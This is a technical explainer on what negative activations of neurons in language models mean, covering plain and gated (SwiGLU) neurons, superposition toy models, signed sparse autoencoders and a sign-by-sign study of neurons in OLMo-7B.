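# Negative activations of individual neurons in language models and what they reveal about how concepts are organised

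## What a neuron's negative activation is

A neuron in a language model is a small unit of computation that outputs one number for each token (a word or piece of a word). To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages where this number is highest. The number can also be negative. In many current models it can go as far below zero as above, and the passages where it is lowest often have no obvious connection to those where it is highest. The meaning of these low values depends on the function the model applies inside its neurons and on some arithmetic inside the transformer, the network design behind most large language models.

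### From the residual stream to the neuron and back

A transformer represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable it is as the next token.

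A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, then processes each token's vector separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. Each block has many neurons. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compares several designs of the block using a base model with 3,072 neurons per block and 768 entries in each token's vector.

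A plain neuron has a vector of input weights, u, and an output vector, v, each as long as the token's own vector. Training sets both, and they stay the same for every input afterwards. For a token whose residual-stream vector (after a rescaling step called normalisation) is x, the neuron computes

z = u · x + b

a = f(z)

and adds a × v to the residual stream. The dot product u · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. It is large and positive when x points roughly along u, large and negative when x points roughly the opposite way, and close to zero when the two are perpendicular. The constant b is a bias, which some models leave out. The weighted sum z is the pre-activation, a name that *Compressing What Matters* (2026) explains by its role as the input to a nonlinear function. That function is f, and what comes out of it, a, is the activation. Confusing z with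 a does little harm on the positive side, where the two are nearly equal. Below zero they can differ enormously.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, call the input side of a neuron its reader, which determines when the neuron responds, and the output vector its writer, which determines what the neuron contributes. The activation is a single number that multiplies the output vector, so its sign sets the direction of the contribution. An activation of 2 adds twice the output vector, while an activation of −2 adds a vector of the same length in the opposite direction. If the output vector raises the score of the token "Paris" by 0.1 per unit of activation, an activation of −2 lowers that score by 0.2. This example counts only the neuron's direct effect on the scores and ignores the normalisation before the unembedding. Later layers also take the result of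 this addition as input, and in the models that Oh and colleagues measured, most neurons acted through later layers while few had a visible effect on the scores.

Whether a neuron suppresses something depends on both the sign of its activation and its output vector, so a negative activation does not necessarily mean suppression. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a particular set of tokens when their activation is positive. A negative activation would raise those scores. A neuron with a positive activation can also weaken, in the residual stream, the direction to which it responds. In the largest of the models that Oh and colleagues trained, with 405 million parameters and plain neurons, 83.2% of the neurons had an output vector pointing more against that direction than along it, compared with half before training.

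### How far below zero a plain neuron can go

The lower limit of a plain neuron's activation depends only on f. ReLU (the rectified linear unit), the oldest of the three functions in common use, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so a ReLU neuron has no negative activations. Whether its pre-activation is −0.1 or −50, it adds nothing to the residual stream.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smooth alternative, GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution is at or below z. They derived it as the mean output of a neuron that passes on its pre-activation z unchanged with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs 0. At z = −0.75, Φ(z) is about 0.23 and GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17. The mathematical analysis in Lee (2023), *GELU Activation Function in Deep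 Learning*, includes this bound. As z becomes more negative than this, Φ(z) shrinks faster than the magnitude of z grows, so the output moves back towards zero.

SiLU, often called Swish, has the same shape with a different weighting: SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed it in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) for programs that learn to play Tetris and Atari games, and they give its minimum as about −0.28, near z = −1.28. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that SiLU is negative for every negative input and approaches zero as the input goes to negative infinity. The values below follow from the formulas.

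| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.278 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |

A plain GELU neuron has its largest negative effect at a pre-activation of −0.75, where it adds −0.17 times its output vector. An input that lowers the pre-activation to −5 makes the neuron add almost nothing. Pre-activations below −0.75 would be common under the standard normal distribution that Hendrycks and Gimpel had in mind, occurring for more than a fifth of inputs.

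This makes the phrase "lowest examples" ambiguous for such a neuron. Ranking by pre-activation gives the inputs that point most directly against the input weights, on which the neuron is in effect switched off, while ranking by activation gives inputs whose pre-activation is only somewhat below zero. The pre-activation also cannot be recovered from the activation alone, because GELU gives about −0.10 at both −0.25 and −1.5. Anyone studying the negative side of a plain neuron therefore has to state which of the two quantities they sorted by.

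The negative range of a plain neuron may still matter. Moving its input from −0.75 to −5 changes the activation by 0.17, and many such small changes can add up in a block with thousands of neurons. The formula only limits how large each change can be, so experiments are needed to find out how much they affect the model.

### Gated neurons

Most of this reasoning fails for the neurons in many newer models. Shazeer's paper took up an earlier idea, the gated linear unit, and put it into the MLP block of the transformer. A gated neuron has a second vector of input weights, g, and computes

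a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

before adding a × v to the residual stream as a plain neuron does. The factor with the nonlinear function is the gate branch and the other is the linear branch. This version has the name SwiGLU; with GELU in place of SiLU it is GEGLU.

Shazeer's argument for the design was that it performed better. He reduced the number of neurons per block from 3,072 to 2,048 so that the extra weights would not make the gated models larger, and trained all versions for 524,288 steps to fill in missing stretches of text. The error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity (lower is better), was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.679 with GELU, compared with 1.633 with GEGLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer did not explain the gain, but the design still spread. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. Gerstner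 and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, add OLMo, and also Gemma, which uses GEGLU.

The linear branch can take any value of either sign, and the gate branch only scales it. If a SiLU neuron has a gate pre-activation of 3 and a linear branch of −4, then SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is 2.86 × −4, or about −11.4. The neuron therefore adds 11.4 times the reverse of its output vector, about forty times the largest reverse contribution that a plain SiLU neuron with the same output vector could make. Here the most negative activation does mark the strongest push in the reverse direction.

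If the linear branch stays at −4 but the gate pre-activation is −1.28, the lowest point of SiLU, the gate branch outputs −0.28 and the activation is positive, about +1.1. If the gate pre-activation falls further, to −10, the activation shrinks to about 0.002. So an activation has the same sign as the linear branch when the gate pre-activation is above zero and the opposite sign when it is below. Activations with the opposite sign are usually weaker, because a negative gate pre-activation multiplies the linear branch by at most 0.28 in magnitude, but they can still be large if the linear branch is large. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) treats the four combinations of gate and linear signs separately for each neuron.

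In a gated neuron, "negative" can refer to the gate pre-activation, the linear branch or the activation. An experimenter who set every negative gate pre-activation to zero would remove the positive activation of +1.1 in the second case and leave the −11.4 in the first unchanged.

### How much of the sign is a convention

Part of the sign of a gated neuron has no bearing on what the model does. Reverse the signs of all the linear branch's weights, replacing u with −u, and reverse the output vector as well, replacing v with −v. The contribution becomes

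SiLU(g · x) × (−u · x) × (−v) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × v

for every possible x. In the worked case the linear branch changes from −4 to +4 and the activation from −11.4 to +11.4, but the neuron now multiplies that activation by −v, and the residual stream receives the same vector as before. Gerstner and Schütze count this symmetry among the basic properties of gated neurons. They disregard the sign of the cosine between gate weights and output vector for the same reason, since a mere relabelling would reverse it.

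Two versions of a gated neuron can have identical effects on the model and still yield different lists in a study that collects only the highest activations, because the top examples of one are the bottom examples of the other. When a model's starting weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero, as is usual, chance determines which version training produces. Someone who looks only at positive activations therefore sees just one side of each gated neuron, selected by chance.

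The size of an activation is also partly a convention. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that multiplying the linear branch's weights by a constant and dividing the output vector by the same constant leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. With a constant of 2, the activation of −11.4 becomes −22.9 and the output vector becomes half as long. We therefore learn little from comparing −11.4 in one neuron with −3 in another until we multiply each by the length of its output vector.

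The gate cannot be relabelled in this way, because SiLU(−z) equals SiLU(z) − z, which differs from −SiLU(z) for every z other than 0. In the worked case, reversing the gate weights and the output vector changes the gate pre-activation to −3, the gate branch to −0.14 and the activation to +0.57. The neuron then adds −0.57 times the original output vector instead of −11.4 times. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) similarly notes that multiplying the gate weights by a constant changes the function the block computes. Whether a gate is open or closed on a given input is therefore a fact about the model rather than a labelling choice. The same is true of the sign of a plain GELU neuron, because GELU obeys the same identity.

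If one group of inputs gives a gated neuron large positive activations and another gives it large negative ones, the neuron moves the residual stream in opposite directions for the two groups, whichever end is labelled positive.

### Why research settled on the positive end

Researchers commonly took a neuron to represent whatever inputs gave it high positive pre-activations. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to ReLU networks, where it was sensible because a neuron with a negative pre-activation outputs zero and has no contribution to explain. Researchers continued the practice after models moved to other activation functions. It still has some justification for plain GELU neurons, because their positive activations have no upper limit and their negative ones stop at −0.17. It has none for gated neurons, because the linear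 branch can take negative values as large as its positive ones.

The habit also affects how researchers judge a neuron's selectivity, which is how well its value separates inputs that contain a concept from inputs that do not. Suppose a gated neuron has an activation near −5 on French text and near 0 on everything else. This separates French from other text as well as an activation near +5 would, but French may not appear in a list of the neuron's highest activations.

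Few neurons are likely to be this simple. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Part of the usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions and so has to place them in overlapping directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* names both as obstacles to reading a network's computation directly from its weights, because one neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation in ways that change with context. Someone who looks only at a polysemantic neuron's positive activations may miss some of its concepts and think it is more selective than it is.

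### Existence, meaning and use

Statements about negative activations conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a neuron has a negative response, which recording its values over a dataset is enough to establish. This shows little by itself, because any set of numbers has a lowest one. The observation carries more weight if the value lies far outside the neuron's usual range and similar inputs produce it again.

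A stronger claim is that the response has a meaning people can name. To find one, a researcher reads the inputs with the lowest values and describes what they share, for example that they are all legal texts. A short list will often suggest some theme or other, so the researcher needs to test the description on text that was not used to write it. The description should predict where the neuron's value will be low and where it will not.

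Lists of examples cannot show whether the model uses a neuron's negative response. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers fix the neuron's value and measure any loss in the model's performance. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which sets the activations of the selected neurons to zero and leaves all other neurons alone. This removes positive and negative activations together, so any loss could come from removing either. To test the negative side, researchers have to leave the positive side intact, as Kong and colleagues did in their study of grammar by zeroing only negative pre-activations.

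A neuron's response can have a clear meaning even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a plain GELU neuron might have a pre-activation of −8 on legal texts and −5 on medical ones. Anyone who looked at the pre-activations could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the neuron's output is zero to five decimal places in both cases, so no later layer can recover the distinction from it. Conversely, ablating the negative range of a gated neuron may damage a model's predictions even though nobody has found a description that fits the inputs producing those activations.

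## Why one neuron can respond oppositely to unrelated concepts

Two concepts can end up at opposite ends of one dimension just because they rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to check by hand. The result concerns how a network stores concepts in a short vector, so applying it to a neuron in a language model requires some further steps.

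### Two concepts in one dimension

The toy network takes a list x of n numbers, each the strength of one concept in the input. Elhage and colleagues generated these lists artificially: each number was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise fell anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to restore x:

h = Wx

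x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents one concept in the compressed list. The transpose of W is then used to restore the concepts. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, each multiplied by its concept's importance.

With two concepts and one dimension, W is a pair of numbers. The network can use the whole dimension for the first concept (W = [1, 0]) or the second (W = [0, 1]), but it then loses the other. It can also use W = [1, −1], which Elhage and colleagues call the antipodal solution. With the biases at zero, this solution gives the following results.

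| Input x | Hidden value h | Before the ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The network recovers each concept perfectly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU sets the other concept's output to zero where it would otherwise show an equally large negative value. When both occur, the weaker one disappears from the output and the stronger one is reduced by the weaker one's strength. A purely linear network has no ReLU to remove the negative values, and Elhage and colleagues note that such a network never gains from storing more concepts than it has dimensions.

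Suppose each concept is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, so both are present in one input in 10,000. The squared error on such an input is twice the square of the smaller number, and this error averages 1/3. If p is the probability that each concept is present, the antipodal solution has an expected error of p²/3. Dropping the second concept and always outputting its average has an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.000033 for sharing the dimension and 0.0033 for dropping a concept, so sharing produces about a hundredth of the error.

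The advantage of storing the two concepts opposite each other shrinks as they become more common, and it disappears at p = 4/7, or about 57%. If the second concept is only a tenth as important as the first, the advantage disappears at 16%, because the more important concept is also distorted whenever the two occur together. These figures assume fixed weights, whereas training can adjust weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and found a similarly abrupt switch between dropping the second concept and storing it opposite the first.

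### How sparsity and co-occurrence change the arrangement

In larger networks the same trade-off produces more varied geometry. When concepts are always present, the network gives the m most important ones a dimension each and ignores the rest. As they become sparser it begins to add others, at first in antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues measured how much room concept i gets by its dimensionality,

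Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the concept's direction and Ŵᵢ the same direction scaled to length 1. A concept with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important concepts and 30 dimensions, the average room per concept stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity.

At other levels of sparsity, the directions formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. In a triangle, each direction has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, and in a pentagon, each has −0.81 with two of the others and +0.31 with the remaining two. Exact opposition is therefore one of several solutions, all of which include some negative overlap. When a single concept is present, only positive overlap causes errors, because the ReLU sets negative overlap to zero. Some concepts may still get no direction. *Emergent phases of superposition*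 (2026), which uses the same toy network, calls this partial representation, and uses full representation for the case where every concept has a direction.

Whether two concepts occur together also affects whether a network stores them as opposites. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on two pairs of concepts. The network placed the members of a pair in opposite directions if they never occurred together, and at right angles if they always did. With three pairs that always occurred together, there was no room for right angles, and the members of each pair ended up side by side. When there was even less room, the network merged them and kept only their sum. The arithmetic above is consistent with this. If two concepts with a frequency of 1% always coincided, storing them as opposites would produce an error of about 0.0033, as much as dropping one of them.

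The network benefits from pairing concepts that seldom occur together, whether they are opposites or unrelated. A true opposite adds little benefit. For a concept with a frequency of 1%, replacing an independent partner with one that never occurs alongside it saves at most 0.000033, about a hundredth of the saving from sharing the dimension. Since a concept has few opposites and perhaps thousands of rare, unrelated potential partners, this mechanism alone would mostly produce unrelated pairs. Elhage and colleagues warn that the neat geometry is probably partly specific to their toy network.

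### From a hidden dimension to a neuron

No nonlinear function acts on the hidden value h, so it is not yet a neuron. Rotating all the directions in W by the same angle does not change the network's output, because the transposed weights undo the rotation. If two antipodal pairs in two dimensions lie one along each axis, each coordinate responds to two concepts with opposite signs. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate responds to all four concepts, positively to two and negatively to two. The pairs remain antipodal under any rotation, but the concepts a single coordinate responds to depend on which rotation is chosen, and that choice is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying an activation function to each.

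The antipodal solution fails if a ReLU is applied to the hidden value. With weights of 1 and −1, the second concept alone gives ReLU(−0.6) = 0, so the network loses it. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a hidden ReLU, using ten concepts and five neurons, and found that neurons went from representing one concept each to several as sparsity increased. But they consider this version a weak model of a real MLP block because the task doesn't require the hidden ReLU. When they allowed hidden biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect. They also trained a network to output the absolute value of its inputs, which can be negative. The simplest way to do this is to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons per input, one for each sign.

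While its gate is open, a gated neuron's activation can be large and positive for one concept and large and negative for the other, whereas a plain GELU neuron's activation can fall only slightly below zero. A later neuron whose input weights point along the gated neuron's output vector could then detect the first concept, and one whose weights point the opposite way could detect the second. This would reproduce the antipodal solution inside a language model, but it is an extrapolation from networks that contained only ReLUs.

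The toy network's output units do have an activation function, a ReLU, so a negative pre-activation can have a clear meaning but no effect. When the first concept occurs alone at a strength of 0.8, the second output unit has a pre-activation of −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

### How much opposition chance produces

Even if training did not arrange concepts in any way, some would weakly oppose a neuron by chance. Suppose a model assigns 10,000 unrelated concepts to random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and a neuron's input weights point exactly along one of them. Cosines between random directions average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. The lowest of 10,000 such cosines is typically about −0.06, or 3.9 standard deviations below zero. The concept with that cosine would have to be about 17 times as strong as the neuron's own concept to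 lower the neuron's input as much as its own concept raises it. Even among a billion pairs of a neuron and a concept, the lowest cosine would be only about −0.09.

But tokens carry many concepts at once, and their small contributions add up. If 100 concepts are present at strength 1, their combined contribution to the neuron's pre-activation has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The lowest of ten million draws from a normal distribution is typically 5.3 standard deviations below the mean, and the twenty lowest are all about 4.6 or more below it. Over ten million tokens, the neuron's lowest pre-activation would therefore be around −0.8, compared with the +1 that its own concept contributes at strength 1.

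So a neuron with one concept at its positive end and nothing stored at its negative end can still have a minimum almost as large in magnitude as its response to that concept, along with many other very low activations. These numbers are only a baseline, because real pre-activations need not follow a normal distribution, and real concepts are neither random in direction nor independent of each other. Still, a very low value is weak evidence that anything is stored at the negative end. A cosine near −1 between two concept directions is stronger evidence of a real opposition, because it practically never arises by chance in thousands of dimensions.

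### Opposed pairs in language models

Looking for such cosines requires a list of the directions a model uses. Nobody has a complete list, so researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In standard designs, a feature's value is zero or positive, so it can never subtract its decoder direction.

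Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, found that features that are active very often typically come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured this mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They compared each feature with every other feature, multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions, and used the highest product as the feature's score. Two cosines of −0.95 give 0.90, whereas random directions in a model of this size would give less than 0.01. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues saw no such duplicates. The trend also held in GPT-2 and for two types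 of autoencoder.

To test whether the autoencoder's training had created these features, Sun and colleagues removed the directions they span from the layer 25 vectors and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned far fewer frequently active features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarely active features had no comparable effect. The signal is therefore in the language model, but the division into two features comes from the autoencoder, which needs one feature for each half of a line because a feature's activation cannot be negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this for the simplest case, an autoencoder that encodes a single number. The best solution has one feature if the number is usually zero and two opposed features if it rarely is. The two features in a pair cannot both be active on the same token, which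 also fits the finding that none of these features is active on more than half of all tokens.

These pairs resemble those in the toy network, but their cause is nearly the opposite. Elhage and colleagues got antipodal pairs when two rare concepts shared a dimension, whereas Sun and colleagues found a single signal, in almost constant use, that the autoencoder had split in two. Their result therefore does not confirm that language models store unrelated rare concepts at opposite ends of a dimension.

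Some of the frequently active directions represent quantities that naturally range from low to high. Several track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. One pair tracks the entropy of the model's output, which is how uncertain its next-token prediction is, and removing a direction in this pair changed that entropy.

Other pairs had no fixed meaning. In one text, one member of a pair in layer 12 seemed to follow facts about a casino and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's vectors towards one member or the other as the model continued a text, then had a language model judge which member's examples each continuation resembled. They list the 11 pairs on which this worked best. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and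 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair may track which of two ideas in the current text is active, though they cannot rule out that it represents a general property that is hard to name.

### Autoencoders whose features can be negative

One way to represent a pair of opposites with a single feature is to let autoencoder features take both signs. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) keep the k values with the largest magnitude for each token, whatever their sign. They argue that the usual ban on negative values splits natural opposites, such as male and female, into separate features. Across four language models, they report more accurate reconstructions than with two standard designs. In sentence pairs that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one of their features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This shows that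 the feature separates the two words when the rest of the sentence is the same, but not that gender drives its most extreme values in ordinary text.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Each feature has an upper and a lower threshold. Its value is zero between them and signed outside them, always along the same direction. They first tested this on artificial data with 128 known lines, each used in both directions. A standard autoencoder lost nearly all of the negative side with 128 features and needed 256 to recover it. The signed version with 128 features reached practically the same error as the standard one with 256.

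They then trained autoencoders on vectors from the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The first two columns of numbers compare a signed autoencoder with a standard one that has twice as many features, both with about 64 active features per token. R² is the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction captures, and dead features never become active. The last column gives the share of the signed autoencoder's features that were active with both signs.

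| Model and location | Change in R² | Change in dead features (percentage points) | Features active with both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | −74 | 28% |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −35 | 14% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54 | 48% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | −82 | 77% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −62 | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41 | 8% |

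The signed autoencoder improves most clearly on the standard one at the MLP output, which is the sum of what a block's neurons write into the residual stream. The gains remain when both autoencoders have the same number of features, so they do not depend on the difference in size. At the attention output, the signed autoencoder reconstructs slightly less well in both comparisons. A signed autoencoder with the full number of features also failed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, where its R² dropped to about zero.

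It is harder to say how common opposed concepts are. The 0.39% given by Wieciech and colleagues is a break-even point, not a measurement. A signed feature needs four extra parameters, but it can replace two ordinary features when their concepts are exact opposites. With vectors of 2,048 entries, signed features use fewer parameters overall once more than 8/2,052 of all concepts belong to such pairs. Wieciech and colleagues treat the shares in the last column as a lower bound on the true proportion, and even the smallest is far above the break-even point.

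That interpretation is doubtful. A feature counts as two-signed if it is active with each sign on at least 32 tokens, whether or not those tokens have anything in common. Activations along almost any direction have two tails, so a feature with a generous threshold can qualify without storing a second concept. The share of two-signed features also varies with the autoencoder. When Wieciech and colleagues trained the AbsTopK design on the same vectors, between 60% and 100% of its features qualified.

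A stricter count found far fewer two-signed features. Wieciech and colleagues took the 64 features with the largest values at each of the six locations and called a feature two-signed only if its weaker peak was at least a third of its stronger one. Twelve qualified at Pythia's attention output, five in its residual stream, three at SmolLM3's attention output, and at most one at each of the other locations. That is 20 to 23 features out of 384, or about 6%. Both MLP outputs, where signed features had helped most, had at most one each, so the benefit there seems to come from many features with modest values on both sides rather than a few strongly opposed concepts. They did not intervene on the features to test whether the language models use either end.

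### True opposites, economical storage or chance

The two concepts that push a neuron in opposite directions may be true opposites, such as pressure that is too high and pressure that is too low. If so, changing only that property in a sentence should move the neuron's value from one end towards the other, and separately trained models should tend to pair the same concepts. The feature for "man" and "woman" passes the first test. Such pairs may also form because they are useful to later layers, which can treat a single line as a scale. However, researchers usually test contrasts they already regard as opposites, so their results are weak evidence of how many of a model's opposed pairs are true opposites.

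If a model stores two unrelated concepts on one neuron to save space, each end of the neuron's range should have a coherent theme, and the two themes should be unrelated. The most distinctive prediction is that when both concepts fall on the same token, they should partly cancel, and the model should handle the weaker one worse than it does elsewhere. Models trained from different starting weights should often pair different concepts, although Elhage and colleagues expect patterns of co-occurrence to make some pairings more likely than others. The toy network shows that this kind of storage can arise and be useful, but the autoencoder results do not yet show that language models rely on it.

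If a neuron's negative responses are due to chance, the texts that activate it most negatively will share no theme, or only one that disappears in a fresh sample of documents, and no concept will have a strongly negative cosine similarity with the neuron's weights. A negative response can also be consistent without having a function. Such a response could come from the interference that superposition leaves in a network's weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

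Some features do not clearly pair either opposite or unrelated concepts. One two-signed feature at Pythia's attention output is positive in a sentence about Parent Revolution, an American education-reform group, and negative in one about Wireless Generation, an education-technology company that belonged to Rupert Murdoch. Wieciech and colleagues present this as a case of opposed evidence on a single line, relying on descriptions that an AI assistant wrote from the most extreme examples. The two subjects are hardly opposites, but they are related enough that they could easily appear in the same article. They could still share a dimension, because each vector belongs to a single token, and one article can cover both subjects without the two ever occurring on the same token.

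## Gated neurons and their four sign combinations

A gated neuron's activation is negative if its gate is open (a gate pre-activation above zero) and its linear branch is negative, or if its gate is closed and its linear branch is positive. The other two combinations of signs make it positive. A list of a neuron's highest and lowest activations will usually contain only open-gate cases, because activations are small when the gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to examine the four combinations separately.

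### Sorting activations by sign

They used OLMo-7B-0424, which has 32 layers and 352,256 neurons, because its training text, a collection called Dolma, is public. They ran the model on a random sample of Dolma containing just over 20 million tokens in 45,734 documents of at most 1,024 tokens each.

Their program computes the gate pre-activation and the linear branch for every neuron and every token, then assigns the token to one of the four sign combinations. For each combination, it counts the occurrences and stores the 16 most extreme values each of the gate pre-activation, the gate branch, the linear branch and the activation. A document can appear only once in each list, so a text that repeats a phrase cannot fill it. The run took about five days on one graphics processor.

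The stored data cover every neuron in the model, but the GLUScope website has pages for only a selected few. Each page gives the frequencies and the extreme texts. The texts are cut off two tokens after the token in question so that a reader can see which word came next.

### A neuron for "again"

Gerstner and Schütze discuss neuron 9634 in the last layer in detail. Its output vector points towards the word "again" and a few similar tokens, so a positive activation raises their scores. Both sets of input weights point away from "again", and the cosine between them is 0.72. They therefore expected the two branches to have the same sign most of the time, which would make most activations positive. If the inputs pointed in random directions, a cosine of 0.72 would give opposite signs on only about a quarter of them. But one of the two opposite-sign combinations alone accounted for 67.7% of tokens.

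| Gate | Linear branch | Share of tokens | Activation | Effect on "again" | What the extreme texts share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Negative | 67.7% | Down to −5.12 | Lowers it | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Closed | Negative | 17.3% | Up to 1.58 | Raises it | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one |
| Open | Positive | 15% together with the row below | Up to 3.48 | Raises it | No obvious pattern |
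| Closed | Positive | 15% together with the row above | Negative | Lowers it | No obvious pattern |

When the gate is open and the linear branch is negative, the neuron makes the model less likely to predict "again" where a similar adverb belongs. Gerstner and Schütze suggest this may stop the model from confusing the two words.

When the gate and linear branches are both negative, the residual stream already points weakly towards "again", for example after the word "once", and the neuron raises the score of "again" further. The activations are small, but reaching 1.58 requires a linear branch of −5.7 or lower, because the gate branch is at most 0.28 in magnitude. A study that collected only the highest activations would probably have missed these texts, because open-gate activations go up to 3.48 and would fill the list.

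Those open-gate texts are much harder to describe. The strongest activation is on "door", where the next word is "often", and the second strongest is on the end of "volcanoes", where the next word is "body". Gerstner and Schütze (2025) suggest that superposition makes some inputs point away from "again" for reasons unrelated to that word, and that the neuron corrects this. They did not test this idea, and such corrections would be hard to distinguish from the chance extremes that any neuron produces over millions of tokens.

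The 2025 study uses the opposite sign convention for the same neuron, so its extremes are +5.12 and −3.48. The neuron's "negative examples" are therefore the adverbs in one paper and the texts about doors and volcanoes in the other.

For this neuron, only the end with the larger activations has a theme. The theme is related to "again", since "meanwhile" and "instead" compete with "again" for the same place in a sentence, but it is not the opposite of "again". The theme also describes only the extremes. The open-gate, negative-linear combination occurred on roughly 13.5 million tokens, and 16 texts cannot show what the neuron does on the rest.

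### Enrichment and depletion

The "again" neuron has the same effect on different inputs for different reasons, and the geometry of its weights explains why. Gerstner and Schütze compare the linear branch's input weights u with the output vector v by their cosine,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A neuron with a cosine of at least 0.5 is an enrichment neuron: when its gate is open, it adds more of the direction that its linear branch responds to. A neuron with a cosine of −0.5 or below is a depletion neuron, which removes some of that direction. Cosines between random directions are far too small for chance to produce values of 0.5.

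If the gate weights g point in a different direction from v, enrichment or depletion also depends on another property of the input. In Gerstner and Schütze's example, u and v both represent "review" as the next word, and g represents the expectation of a verb. Neurons whose linear weights are not aligned with v fall into two further classes. Proportional change neurons write along their gate direction by an amount that depends on the linear branch, while orthogonal output neurons write in a direction that neither set of input weights responds to.

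The table shows how common each class is in OLMo-7B-0424. It combines the main classes with the variants that Gerstner and Schütze call atypical.

| Class | cos(u, v) | Magnitude of cos(g, v) | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.5 or above | 0.5 or above | 260 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | 0.5 or above | Below 0.5 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | −0.5 or below | 0.5 or above | 847 | 0.24% |
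| Conditional depletion | −0.5 or below | Below 0.5 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | In between | 0.5 or above | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

The "again" neuron is a depletion neuron, with a cosine of −0.85 between u and v. About one neuron in 400 is a depletion neuron.

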